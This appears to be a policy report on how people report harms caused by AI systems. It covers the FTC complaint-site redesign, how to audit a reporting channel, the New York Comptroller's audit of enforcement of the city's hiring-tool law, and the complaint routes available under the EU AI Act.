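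Suppose a person harmed by an AI system values action on her complaint at $200 and the effort of reporting at $20. She will report if she thinks the chance of action is above 10%. Halving the effort lowers that threshold to 5%, but someone who puts the chance at 1% still won't report. An overseer that only shortens its form will therefore not hear from people who think it almost certainly won't act.

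Whether their belief is a burden depends on whether it is true. If an overseer acts on reports but never tells anyone, people underestimate $p$ because they lack information. That is close to a learning cost, and the overseer could reduce it by publishing what it did. If the overseer rarely acts, people are judging it fairly, and an easier form would mainly lead them to spend time on reports that achieve nothing. FRA's figures show how common the belief is but not how accurate it is. Some of the patients based theirs on experience, since they complained of hearing nothing after earlier reports. Others may have been treated badly by one institution and wrongly assumed that another would not listen.

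People can also be right that a complaint won't resolve their own case but wrong that it won't help anyone else. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints, but it uses them to spot new frauds and as evidence against companies. On its old complaint website, the FTC told people near the start that it could not resolve their case. Many people in usability tests said this made filing a complaint seem like a waste of time.

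### What happened when complaining became easier

These studies all find gaps in reporting, but none isolates friction as the cause. *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) comes closest to testing this, by studying what happened when the FTC replaced its complaint website overnight in October 2020. The new site cut the process from seven steps to two and offered fewer, clearer categories, with "something else" for problems that fit none of them. People could tell their story in the first step rather than the sixth. The home page now carried the slogan "Report to help fight fraud!" and explained how the FTC shares reports with law enforcement.

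Grosz and Raval looked for a sudden jump in daily complaints on the day of the change, using data from 60 days on either side. Completed online complaints rose by 28%. The number of visitors did not change significantly, but the share who finished a complaint rose by about seven percentage points. Complaints by phone and to other bodies did not change significantly. The share of people who volunteered their age rose by 13 points, and the share who named the company or person that had defrauded them rose by almost six.

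This is good evidence that the old website was losing people who had already decided to complain. The FTC reduced the effort required and made its message more encouraging at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The agency also issued a press release that day, but this probably mattered little, since visits did not rise and a later press release had no significant effect on total online complaints. Some of the extra complaints were not new to the FTC. Several of the topics that grew concerned identity theft, for which the agency runs a separate website. The study also provides no evidence about victims who never found the site.

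The redesign changed which harms people reported. Complaints about telemarketing rose by 66%, and complaints about impostors, such as callers pretending to be from a government agency, rose by 53%. In both cases many people receive the call but few lose money, so those who complain are mostly warning others. The share of complainants who reported a financial loss did not fall, but words about buying and paying became less common. The old form had apparently filtered out reports from people with little personally at stake, some of which would have helped an agency looking for patterns.

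The new site did not narrow the racial gap. Judging by complainants' names, complaints rose by 31% among white people and 34% among Asian people, compared with 27% among Black people and 24% among Latinos. This fits Raval's view that difficulty with the form was not what kept minority victims from complaining. The new site did seem to help other people who had struggled with the old one. Complaints were 36% shorter, and their reading level was about one school grade lower. More came from neighbourhoods where income, education, household size and race had together predicted few complaints.

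### Bias by group and bias by kind of harm

Reporting can therefore mislead an overseer in two ways. Some people are less likely than others to report the same harm (bias by group), and some harms are less likely to be reported no matter who suffers them (bias by kind of harm).

When some groups complain less than others, complaint counts can make a badly affected community look safe. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, analysed 7.1 million US complaints from 2014 to 2018 and found fewer per head in heavily Hispanic areas. After Raval corrected for reluctance to complain, Hispanic and other areas appeared to suffer fraud at similar rates. The correction is based on nine enforcement cases and assumes that they are typical of fraud in general.

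The pattern also depended on the channel, so a group that rarely complains to one agency may complain more often to another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about financial products, heard much more from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC did. Its focus on financial products explained only part of the difference for Black areas and none of it for college-educated ones.

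Complaints over-represent harms that are sudden and easy to attribute. An unauthorised charge appears on a bank statement with a date, an amount and a company's name. Someone who takes a useless supplement gets no such clear sign of harm, and may even credit the supplement with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Raval gives pyramid schemes as another example, because people who lose money in them may blame their own lack of ability. More severe harms are also reported more often. In FRA's survey of Muslims, 30% of victims of racist violence reported the most recent attack, compared with 12% for racist harassment.

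Dangerous advice from a chatbot is easier to recognise as harm than an unfair rejection by a hiring tool. AI incident databases built from news stories already lean towards acute, dramatic events, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Suppose a hiring tool crashes during 100 applications and marks down 1,000 other applicants for their accents without telling them. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second complain, the regulator receives 20 complaints about crashes and 10 about accents, although the accent problem affected ten times as many people.

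The two biases need different remedies. When a group doubts that anyone will listen, Raval suggests working with local community organisations to persuade people that their input is valued and would help their community. That would do little for the applicants with accents, who have no reason to suspect the tool. The regulator would have to test the tool or examine its decisions to find that harm.

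## How to audit a reporting channel

A burden audit looks for the points in a reporting channel where people give up or their reports get lost. Surveys of victims show how many people don't report, but seldom identify these points. To find them, the auditor follows a realistic case from the original harm to the overseer's records and writes down what each step requires. The method adapts Sunstein's sludge audit, in which an institution searches its own procedures for friction it cannot justify. An outsider can do much of the work without the overseer's help.

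### Trace the path from harm to record

The complaint form is the obvious place to start, but by the time anyone opens it, the channel may already have lost most of the people it exists for. Mengesha and colleagues set out six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database, and with small changes they fit a regulator too. For the rejected job applicant in New York, they look like this:

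1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody can notice it. She sees the rejection but not the score behind it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system was at fault. She would have to know that software screened her.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of the harm, and it survives. She keeps the rejection email and any notice about the tool, while the employer may keep the score.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it. She decides to complain.
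5. Capture: the channel picks up the report. An operator on the city's 311 line passes her to the right agency, which logs the complaint under the right heading.
6. Scope: the report fits the channel's definitions. The agency agrees that the law covers the tool.

Losses compound, so if half of all cases survived each of six stages, only one in 64 would reach the end. Mengesha and colleagues expect an American chatbot's shocking output to get through easily once it goes viral. They think a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is unlikely to get through, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist reports it. They place bias cases that people take to court in between. This ranking is their judgement, and they do not measure the loss at any stage.

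The hardest stage depends on the channel. An engineer at an AI company may spot a fault and its cause immediately, then struggle to decide whether to disclose it. A chatbot user usually has a record of what went wrong, because the conversation is still in the app, but may not know that anyone wants to see it.

The order can also change. Some web forms open with eligibility questions, which test scope before the channel has captured anything. If the form turns someone away at that point and keeps no count, the overseer won't know that the person tried to use the channel.

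### Write down what each stage demands

For each stage, the auditor lists what a person has to know, do, hand over and risk. The sheet below has ten items, and its last column applies them to New York's hiring-tool law. The answers come from the 2023 guide by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) and the agency's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, as it stood in August 2026. Where these sources don't answer a question, the column gives a possible test.

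| Item | What to record | New York's hiring-tool complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge presupposed | What someone must know before she can begin | That the employer used a covered tool, and that an audit, a published summary or a notice was missing |
| Clicks and minutes | Effort from the first search or phone call to the confirmation | Include the search for the employer's published audit |
| Mandatory fields | Which blanks stop the form, and which only look compulsory | The guide tells people to give the tool's name; submit a test complaint without it |
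| Identification | Name, account or proof of identity, and who will see it | No account needed; ask whether the employer learns who complained |
| Languages | Languages of the page, form, phone line and reply | File a test complaint in Spanish and see what language the answer is in |
| Documents | Evidence requested, and whether the reporter could have it | Details of any notice, which an applicant has only if the employer sent one |
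| Deadlines | Time limits for reporting, answering questions and appealing | Ask how long after a rejection DCWP will accept a complaint |
| Eligibility rules | Who may report, about what, and who decides | Three listed breaches; discrimination goes to another agency |
| Acknowledgement | Whether and when a receipt or case number arrives | An account makes tracking easier; check what people without one receive |
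| Outcome | What the overseer did, and what it told the reporter | Follow each test complaint until DCWP closes it |

The auditor should fill in the sheet while using the channel as a reporter would, without relying on what staff know about how it works.

Eligibility rules deserve particular attention because even a short rule can depend on facts that the reporter cannot learn. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that New York City's rules cover a hiring tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The complaint page lists three breaches that a rejected applicant can report, but an employer commits them only if its tool is covered, and the applicant cannot see how the employer used the output.

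The audit sheet should also include small signs of neglect. In August 2026, the DCWP page still listed July 5, 2023 as the date the agency "will begin enforcement" of the law. A visitor could reasonably wonder whether anyone maintains the page or reads submissions made through it.

### Run realistic cases through the channel

To find out how a channel works in practice, the auditor has to send cases through it and check where they end up, because its instructions show only how it should work.

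The test cases should be worded the way the channel's intended users would speak. A caller who asks for "the Local Law 144 team" tests the service a lawyer would get, but most applicants would say something closer to "I think a computer turned me down for a job." A useful set for New York would include a clear breach, a case where the caller does not know the tool's name, a claim of discrimination that belongs to another agency, and a caller who speaks little English. The auditor should then check in the overseer's own system whether each case arrived and how staff labeled it. This requires the overseer's cooperation or an official auditor's powers.

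A few test calls are enough to show that a reporting channel is failing, but not to estimate precisely how often it fails. If 9 of 12 calls go to the wrong place, the failure rate in the sample is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. An auditor therefore needs more calls to find out whether a repair worked than to find out whether one is necessary.

Test cases use up staff time and can contaminate the data, so someone senior at the overseer should know about them and remove them afterwards. An invented incident is a bad way to test a public database because it could end up in other people's research. An auditor can instead submit a real incident that the database has missed.

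Even a good test caller skips the first two stages, because the script tells him that an AI system harmed him. Auditors can test those stages by showing people an ordinary rejection email, with or without a notice about the AI tool, and asking what they think happened and what they would do next. If nobody mentions software, improving the phone line will not help much.

### Find where people drop out

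A website's logs can show how many people reach each page and how many leave there. Suppose 1,000 people visit a complaint page. Of these, 400 start the form, 360 finish the questions about the job, 120 get past the question about the tool's name, and 110 submit a complaint. Two-thirds of the people who reach the tool question leave there, so it is the first thing to change. More people, 600, leave before starting the form, but some of them may have come for something else, such as advice for employers.

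Someone who leaves the page has still been served well if she learned there that her complaint belongs with the Commission on Human Rights and took it there. The auditor can find out how often this happens by asking the Commission how many people arrive that way, or by putting a one-question survey on the exit page.

Phone lines need auditing too. The auditor can compare how many people called about a problem with how many complaints staff recorded, and review a sample of the calls that led to no recorded complaint. Breaking the figures down by language, neighbourhood or device may show that a step most people manage easily stops almost everyone in one group.

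A channel's logs start when a person arrives, so they don't cover people who never looked for it. A complaint page can have a high completion rate because only the most determined and best-informed victims reach it.

### Record what the reporter hears back

The auditor should keep following a test case after the overseer receives it. She should record how long the acknowledgement took, whether it came from a person, whether the reporter can add information later, and whether anyone told the reporter how the case ended. She should record separately what the overseer did, because an overseer may investigate a complaint thoroughly and tell the reporter nothing, which leaves the reporter no reason to think that complaining again is worth the trouble.

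The wording of replies also matters, because "We have closed your case" could mean that the agency fined the employer, found no breach or never investigated. An overseer that can't discuss an individual case can still tell people how many complaints it received that year and what it did with them.

### What a stopwatch misses

Minutes and clicks are easy to count, but they measure only part of the burden and are particularly poor at capturing psychological costs. Typing a name takes three seconds, yet an engineer who fears losing her job may close the page when asked for hers. A paid tester won't detect this problem because his job isn't at risk. Counting minutes can mislead even when nobody is afraid. Bhargava and Manoli found that a longer tax-credit worksheet reduced claims, although readers apparently did not see it as much extra work.

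An auditor can still record the features of a channel that might frighten people, such as whether the accused company learns who complained, whether the form warns of penalties for false statements before it mentions protection, and whether a victim has to describe the same distressing event to several members of staff. People from the groups the channel is meant to serve can go through the form and say what worries them at each step, and some of those who quit may agree to an interview. A channel with enough traffic could offer anonymity to a random half of its visitors and compare how many in each half finish.

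An auditor can't sensibly add the results of these methods to the time in minutes, so the sheet should list the two side by side. The methods also miss people who are too frightened to approach the channel.

### The state's audit of New York's hiring-tool law

On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors read the agency's policies and also tested the complaint route. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that they interviewed staff at DCWP, the Commission on Human Rights and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which advises DCWP on technical questions. They also called 311 with test complaints, went through the online complaint process, examined call-centre data and repeated a compliance review that DCWP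 had already done.

DCWP received two complaints in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article. That figure is consistent with Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), which reports "very few" complaints. Columbia News Service had found none by September 2024, so the two complaints probably arrived after that.

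The test calls showed one reason. According to DLA Piper, 75% of them went to the wrong place instead of DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to submit the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. For a real applicant, that advice would be worse than a dropped call because it would expose her to the company she was complaining about. Staff did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so real complaints may also be recorded under other headings in the city's records.

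The auditors found that the online instructions were unclear and did not explicitly explain how to complain about a hiring tool. DCWP's 2023 guide did contain a section on complaints, so the criticism presumably concerns the complaint process itself. The agency's records also lacked information on what some complaints were about and how they ended.

A complaint that got through might still have achieved little. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the audits' quality and methods, the auditors' independence and the way companies had posted the results. DLA Piper says the Comptroller blamed DCWP's failure to use its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the technology office. DCWP has not confirmed the 17 potential breaches, but the gap suggests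 that staff could have read a sound complaint and seen nothing wrong.

Of the six stages, the Comptroller's work tested capture best, and repeating the compliance review also tested the judgement of the staff who decide cases. It tested detection and attribution much less. The test callers already knew they had a complaint about a hiring tool, and the methods Timko and Schmidt list do not include asking job applicants what they knew.

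### What two complaints could and could not show

Shortly before the audit period ended, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, and that it would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" by educating people first (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga did not claim that the lack of complaints proved compliance. But in its response to the audit, according to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. An agency that relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and whose phone line loses most of those complaints, would see little evidence of violations whether or not they were widespread.

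Misrouting cannot explain the whole shortfall. If real callers fared like the test callers, one in four got through, so two complaints would imply about eight attempts. Allowing for chance might raise that estimate to around 30, which is still very few for two years of hiring in New York. People who complained online did not depend on 311. So either there was little to complain about, or most potential complaints were lost before anyone called.

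The most likely place is the start. Employers must tell candidates that they use a covered tool, and DCWP's complaint page says they must do so ten business days in advance. An applicant who receives the notice learns about the tool from an employer that has met at least this part of the law. An employer that uses a tool without sending notice commits the violation that an applicant is best placed to report, but she has no reason to suspect it. The students in *Null Compliance* found few notices, which is consistent with this but does not prove it.

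This explanation fits the evidence well, but the audit did not test it. Applicants might just as easily have known about the tools but thought complaining was pointless, and some employers had stopped using the tools.

The 17 potential problems are also inconclusive. They are evidence that not every company was complying, especially since they came from companies that had at least published an audit. Companies that had published nothing were outside both reviews. But few job seekers could tell that an auditor lacked independence or had used the wrong data. An overseer has to look for those problems itself, because they could have drawn no complaints even with a perfect phone line and well-informed applicants.

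The low count does show that complaints were not working as a way to detect violations. To help explain why, DCWP could survey recent applicants to companies that publish notices, asking whether they saw a notice, understood it and knew where to complain. If hardly anyone remembered a notice, the agency would know to work on the notices before the form. If most people had read them and found nothing wrong, the low count would be less worrying, at least for those companies.

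### The city's response and what changed in 2026

DCWP declined the Comptroller's recommendation to find out why people so rarely complain. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training across its divisions, and a system to track complaints from arrival to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office and to ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it would not set up a process to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or fully investigate the potential breaches the auditors had found, though it might review some of them.

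DCWP cited limited resources. Mayuga had told the Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The law itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Timko and Schmidt write that it allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used this power, though earlier accounts held that DCWP could not look for violations unprompted.

The agency and the auditors also disagreed about outreach. Mayuga described several roundtables and messages to community groups, faith organisations and business associations, but the auditors found that DCWP had done very little. Both may be fair, since the three roundtables listed on the complaint page all took place in May 2023, before enforcement began.

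The agency has changed considerably since then. In May 2026, its new commissioner told the Council that DCWP was authorized to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, but had only 409 in post (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Levine listed settlements and lawsuits over delivery workers' pay, fast-food schedules and hidden fees, but did not mention the hiring-tool law. By November, the law firm WilmerHale was warning companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities, and advising them to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which could make it easier to look for violations that nobody has reported.

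New legislation has done less for complainants so far. Local Law 25, printed in NYC Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change the complaint route. Introduction 919, a bill introduced in May 2026, would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online complaint portal and a duty to inform the public, according to a summary from NYC Council (2026). The bill was still in committee in June.

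Hoodline describes the proposed office as a place to take complaints about hiring, housing and credit. The summary is narrower, and covers AI that breaks "consumer protection laws" enforceable by the commissioner. It is unclear whether a law about job applicants counts as a consumer protection law. Channels lose reports at the scope stage because of questions like this, and the Council could answer this one in the bill. A portal would also let people bypass 311, but an applicant would still need a reason to suspect that a tool had screened her.

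Repeating the Comptroller's test calls would be an easy way to check whether DCWP has kept its promises. If callers now reach the agency but complaints remain close to zero, something other than failed calls must explain the low number, and it would be harder to justify not asking applicants about it.

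## Complaining to a regulator under the EU AI Act

New York's hiring law gives a rejected applicant one agency to complain to. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, where to complain depends on who built the system, who used it and which country is involved. National bodies called market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules on most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also been solely responsible for some AI systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as "an essential contribution" to enforcing the law.

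### What Article 85 gives and leaves out

Article 85 lets any person or organisation "having grounds to consider" that someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant authority. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The complainant does not have to be the victim and, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, does not seem to need to show any damage, so a company could complain about a competitor.

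The authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance work and handle them under procedures it sets itself. Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate a complaint, reply by any date or tell the complainant how the case ended. Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, warns that leaving the procedures to each country could make protection uneven.

EU data protection law demands more of authorities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can complain about the use of her own data, and the authority must handle the complaint. Court opinions on BAILII and vLex quote the authority's duties to investigate "to the extent appropriate" and to inform the complainant of progress and outcome within a reasonable period. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or she hears nothing for three months, Article 78 lets her take it to court.

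The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this right on 18 June 2026, when it ruled that a data protection authority may not reject a complaint merely because the complainant is also suing (Digital Policy Alert, *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling*). According to the law firm E+H's *Parallel, not exclusive*, the Court also reasoned that an authority must act if it finds an infringement that it has the power to remedy.

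The AI Act gives people no right to sue a company for breaking it, so enforcement falls almost entirely on the AI Office and the national authorities, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes. The lawmakers explain their reasoning in the Act's preamble, where *Recital 170* (European Commission) states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. On this view, an Article 85 complaint alerts the authorities to a possible violation, and the victim seeks a remedy under another law.

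That is reasonable only if she can find the other law. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms have increased the number of procedures but made it less clear how to use them. They also describe general principles that might help a complainant whom an authority ignores. Authorities owe people good administration even when a statute does not mention it, and national procedures must not make it "virtually impossible or excessively difficult" to exercise an EU right. But she would have to persuade a court to read into Article 85 protections that the GDPR states explicitly.

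Under the Act, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. It must give reasons if it declines and report major developments if it goes ahead. An individual who sends the same information has no right to any of these responses.

### Getting an explanation, and when each rule applies

A complainant needs grounds, and a person turned down by software may have none until somebody explains the decision. Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the AI system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring and education. The decision must have legal or similarly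 significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A person can complain under Article 85 without first requesting an explanation under Article 86, but an explanation could supply grounds for the complaint. Someone with no reason to request one would not learn this way that AI was involved.

The dates complicate this. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the Act. These are the dates that matter most to a complainant, from Osborne Clarke's text and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*:

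| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Articles 85 and 86 and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
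| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 to 55 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that the right covers no systems until then, and the text of the Act does not make clear whether that is correct.

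If a high-risk system is already on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. So a private employer that keeps using an unchanged 2026 hiring tool might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86.

### Three routes and what they demand

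There have been three complaint routes since summer 2026. According to a European Commission page, the AI Office has a web form for complaints about the AI systems it supervises. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a second route for companies that build AI systems on another firm's model. Complaints about AI systems that the AI Office does not supervise go to national authorities. People with a professional connection to AI providers or deployers can also report anonymously through a separate tool.

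| | AI Office complaint tool | Downstream providers' channel | National authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone with grounds | A provider whose AI system uses someone else's general-purpose model | Anyone with grounds |
| Subject | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | Other AI systems |
| Method | Web form, in any official EU language | Signed form sent by email, in any official EU language | Each country decides |
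| Identification | Name and contact details | Name, contact details and reasons for qualifying as a downstream provider | Each country decides |
| Other requirements | Country of the incident and a detailed description | A reasoned case with enough information to assess the breach | Each country decides |
| Response | Reference number; notice if the complaint is out of scope; possible referral | Reference number; notice if the complaint is out of scope or ineligible | Each country decides |

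On the first route, filling in the form is probably easier than working out whether one may use it. To do that, the complainant has to understand Article 75(1), which puts two kinds of systems under the AI Office. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. PPC Land, a news site on digital advertising, lists Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search among these platforms and search engines.

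As exceptions to the first group, national authorities oversee AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. PPC Land noticed that the tool's page listed fewer exceptions than the Act does, so even a careful reader could pick the wrong regulator.

The Commission's page then tells people not to use the form for matters outside the AI Act, breaches of other EU laws, breaches of national laws, breaches of Articles 53 to 55, or complaints under Article 89(2). The last two exclusions mean little to anyone who has not read the Act. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, is easier to follow. It says that consumers and affected individuals can use the tool and describes each of the two groups of systems in one sentence.

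The second route requires more information. Under Article 89(2), complainants must name a contact point at the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why they believe the provider broke them. According to the privacy statement for this route, which PPC Land also examined, the Commission collects the complainant's full name, email address and postal address, and will not process a complaint that lacks mandatory information. It keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file, then moves the file to its historical archives. The company complained about can see the file when it exercises its right to defend itself.

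PPC Land predicts that this will affect how often companies complain, since many would be accusing a supplier they depend on. The prediction is sensible, because a small company whose business relies on the model may put up with poor documentation rather than be named in a file its supplier can read.

### A rejected job applicant

If the applicant from New York were instead looking for work in an EU country and suspected that software had rejected her, her complaint about the employer would normally go to the national authority.

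A job applicant may have little to allege under the AI Act before December 2027, because the specific duties for hiring tools do not apply until then. Those duties include telling people that a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, so she may not learn that she has anything to complain about. She might already have a case, though, if for example the tool judged her emotions from a video interview, because the Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace.

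The GDPR's right of access gives her a better starting point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this right alongside Article 86. She can ask the employer whether it made an automated decision about her, and ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that the right includes an explanation of how the system actually used a person's data to reach its result.

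Her employer might reply that the GDPR's special rules do not apply because they concern decisions made solely by automated means, and a person made this one. The Court has read that condition broadly, which is one reason AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, thinks Article 86 may add little. Article 86 could still help where a manager made the final choice based on a score. In either case, an accurate explanation may be useless to her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who argued that an explanation has to help a person contest or correct the decision.

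If the employer refuses to answer, she can complain to the data protection authority and go to court if she hears nothing from it for three months. For now, this puts her in a stronger position than any complaint under the AI Act would.

Choosing where to complain is harder if the employer used a screening tool inside LinkedIn, because the applicant cannot be expected to know whether the tool's provider or the employer was at fault. The AI Office supervises the provider, but it supervises a deployer, here the employer, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. A complaint about the tool's design would therefore go to the AI Office, while one about the employer's use of it would go to the national authority.

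If she suspects discrimination, she might also go to an equality body. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation on high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority, and ask that authority to have a system tested. This could spare her from proving how the tool works. But much of the documentation will not be required until the high-risk rules apply, and the FRA survey of Muslims in the EU found that few victims of discrimination approach an equality body.

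### A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot

A chatbot has encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, and his mother has found the conversation on his phone. Unlike the applicant, she knows that an AI system was involved and has a record of what it wrote.

Article 85 covers breaches of the Act, and harm to a child is not automatically a breach, so the mother first has to find a rule that the company may have broken. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties now apply to products that talk to users, whether or not they are high-risk. But a chatbot could tell the boy plainly that it was a machine and still encourage him to hurt himself.

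The Act's prohibited practices may fit better. They include AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Even a lawyer would find it hard to judge whether a conversation meets that test. A parent needs only grounds to complain, not proof, but the form asks for a description of the alleged infringement, so she might well conclude that she has to make the legal case herself.

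Her second difficulty is working out which regulator should receive the complaint. If the boy used ChatGPT, the complaint goes to the AI Office, because OpenAI made both the app and the model. If he used a companion app from a small company that pays to use OpenAI's model, it goes to a national authority. If he used an assistant inside Instagram, it goes to the AI Office, whoever made the model. The three could look much the same on his phone, and the mother may have no way of finding out which model the companion app uses.

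If the mother starts with the AI Office and her complaint is out of scope, the Office promises to tell her and may, with her consent, pass the complaint to the right authority. Starting with a national authority is riskier. That authority may ask the AI Office to assess a system, but it must give well-founded reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office sends its answer to the national contact point, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to tell the mother.

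After receiving her Article 85 complaint, the AI Office can use its investigative powers even before it formally opens an investigation. It can demand explanations from the company and order it to preserve data, such as chat logs that might otherwise disappear. It can also fine the company, but the money goes into the EU budget, so the family would have to seek compensation under another law.

For the mother, then, the main benefit of complaining is that other children may be safer. Under the Act, the AI Office's power to penalise a breach expires after five years, counted from the end of the breach if it was continuous. That is longer than many deadlines, which helps because a grieving parent may take some time to file a complaint.

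### A user who suspects a model provider

The third person uses a general-purpose model and thinks its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. These articles require providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

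The EU has no dedicated form for this person. The AI Office's complaint tool excludes Articles 53 to 55 and refers complainants to the downstream channel, which accepts complaints only from downstream providers. The anonymous tool covers general-purpose models but requires a professional connection. National authorities cannot enforce these articles because the Act reserves that power for the Commission.

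Article 85 lets anyone complain about an infringement of "the provisions of this Regulation", without excluding the provisions on general-purpose models. However, it directs complaints to market surveillance authorities, which have no power over the duties those provisions place on model providers. A user can therefore complain about a breach of these duties, but the authority that receives the complaint cannot use it directly.

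He has a few indirect options. He could write to the AI Office anyway, since it can monitor model providers without a formal complaint. He could send his evidence to a national authority, which may ask the Commission to use its powers if it needs help with its own work. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk at EU level. None of these options gives him a reference number or requires anyone to reply under the complaint procedures.

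A hobbyist who releases a small app built on the model could argue that he may use the complaint channel for downstream providers, but someone who only talks to the model could not. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals and covers products offered free of charge.

Companies sometimes accept these complaints themselves. People can use OpenAI's form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, to complain if they believe the company is breaking the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. An author who thinks OpenAI misused her books could use it, but her complaint would go to the company she is accusing. The form also covers only one of the subjects in Articles 53 to 55.

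The exclusion makes some sense, but it selects complainants by their commercial position when what matters is whether they have evidence. Ordinary users can't see much of what these articles require, and they could send the AI Office thousands of complaints about bad answers that break no rule on models. A downstream company can at least tell whether it received the documentation it was owed. But anyone can check whether a provider has published a training-data summary, and a photographer may know more about a copyright breach than an app developer does.

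The complaint could also fail because the provider's deadline to comply has not passed. A provider whose model was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027, so the user would have to check the model's release date before alleging a breach.

### Countries without a working route

For most AI systems, people can complain under Article 85 only if there is a national authority that accepts complaints. EU countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires by 17 June 2026, 12 had done so in part, and six had designated none.

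A designated authority may still be hard to find. The Commission publishes a list of single points of contact, the bodies that are supposed to deal with the public where a country has several authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the list in summer 2026 included Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain subject to final national decisions. The same eight countries were on an April copy of the list, so apparently none had been added since then.

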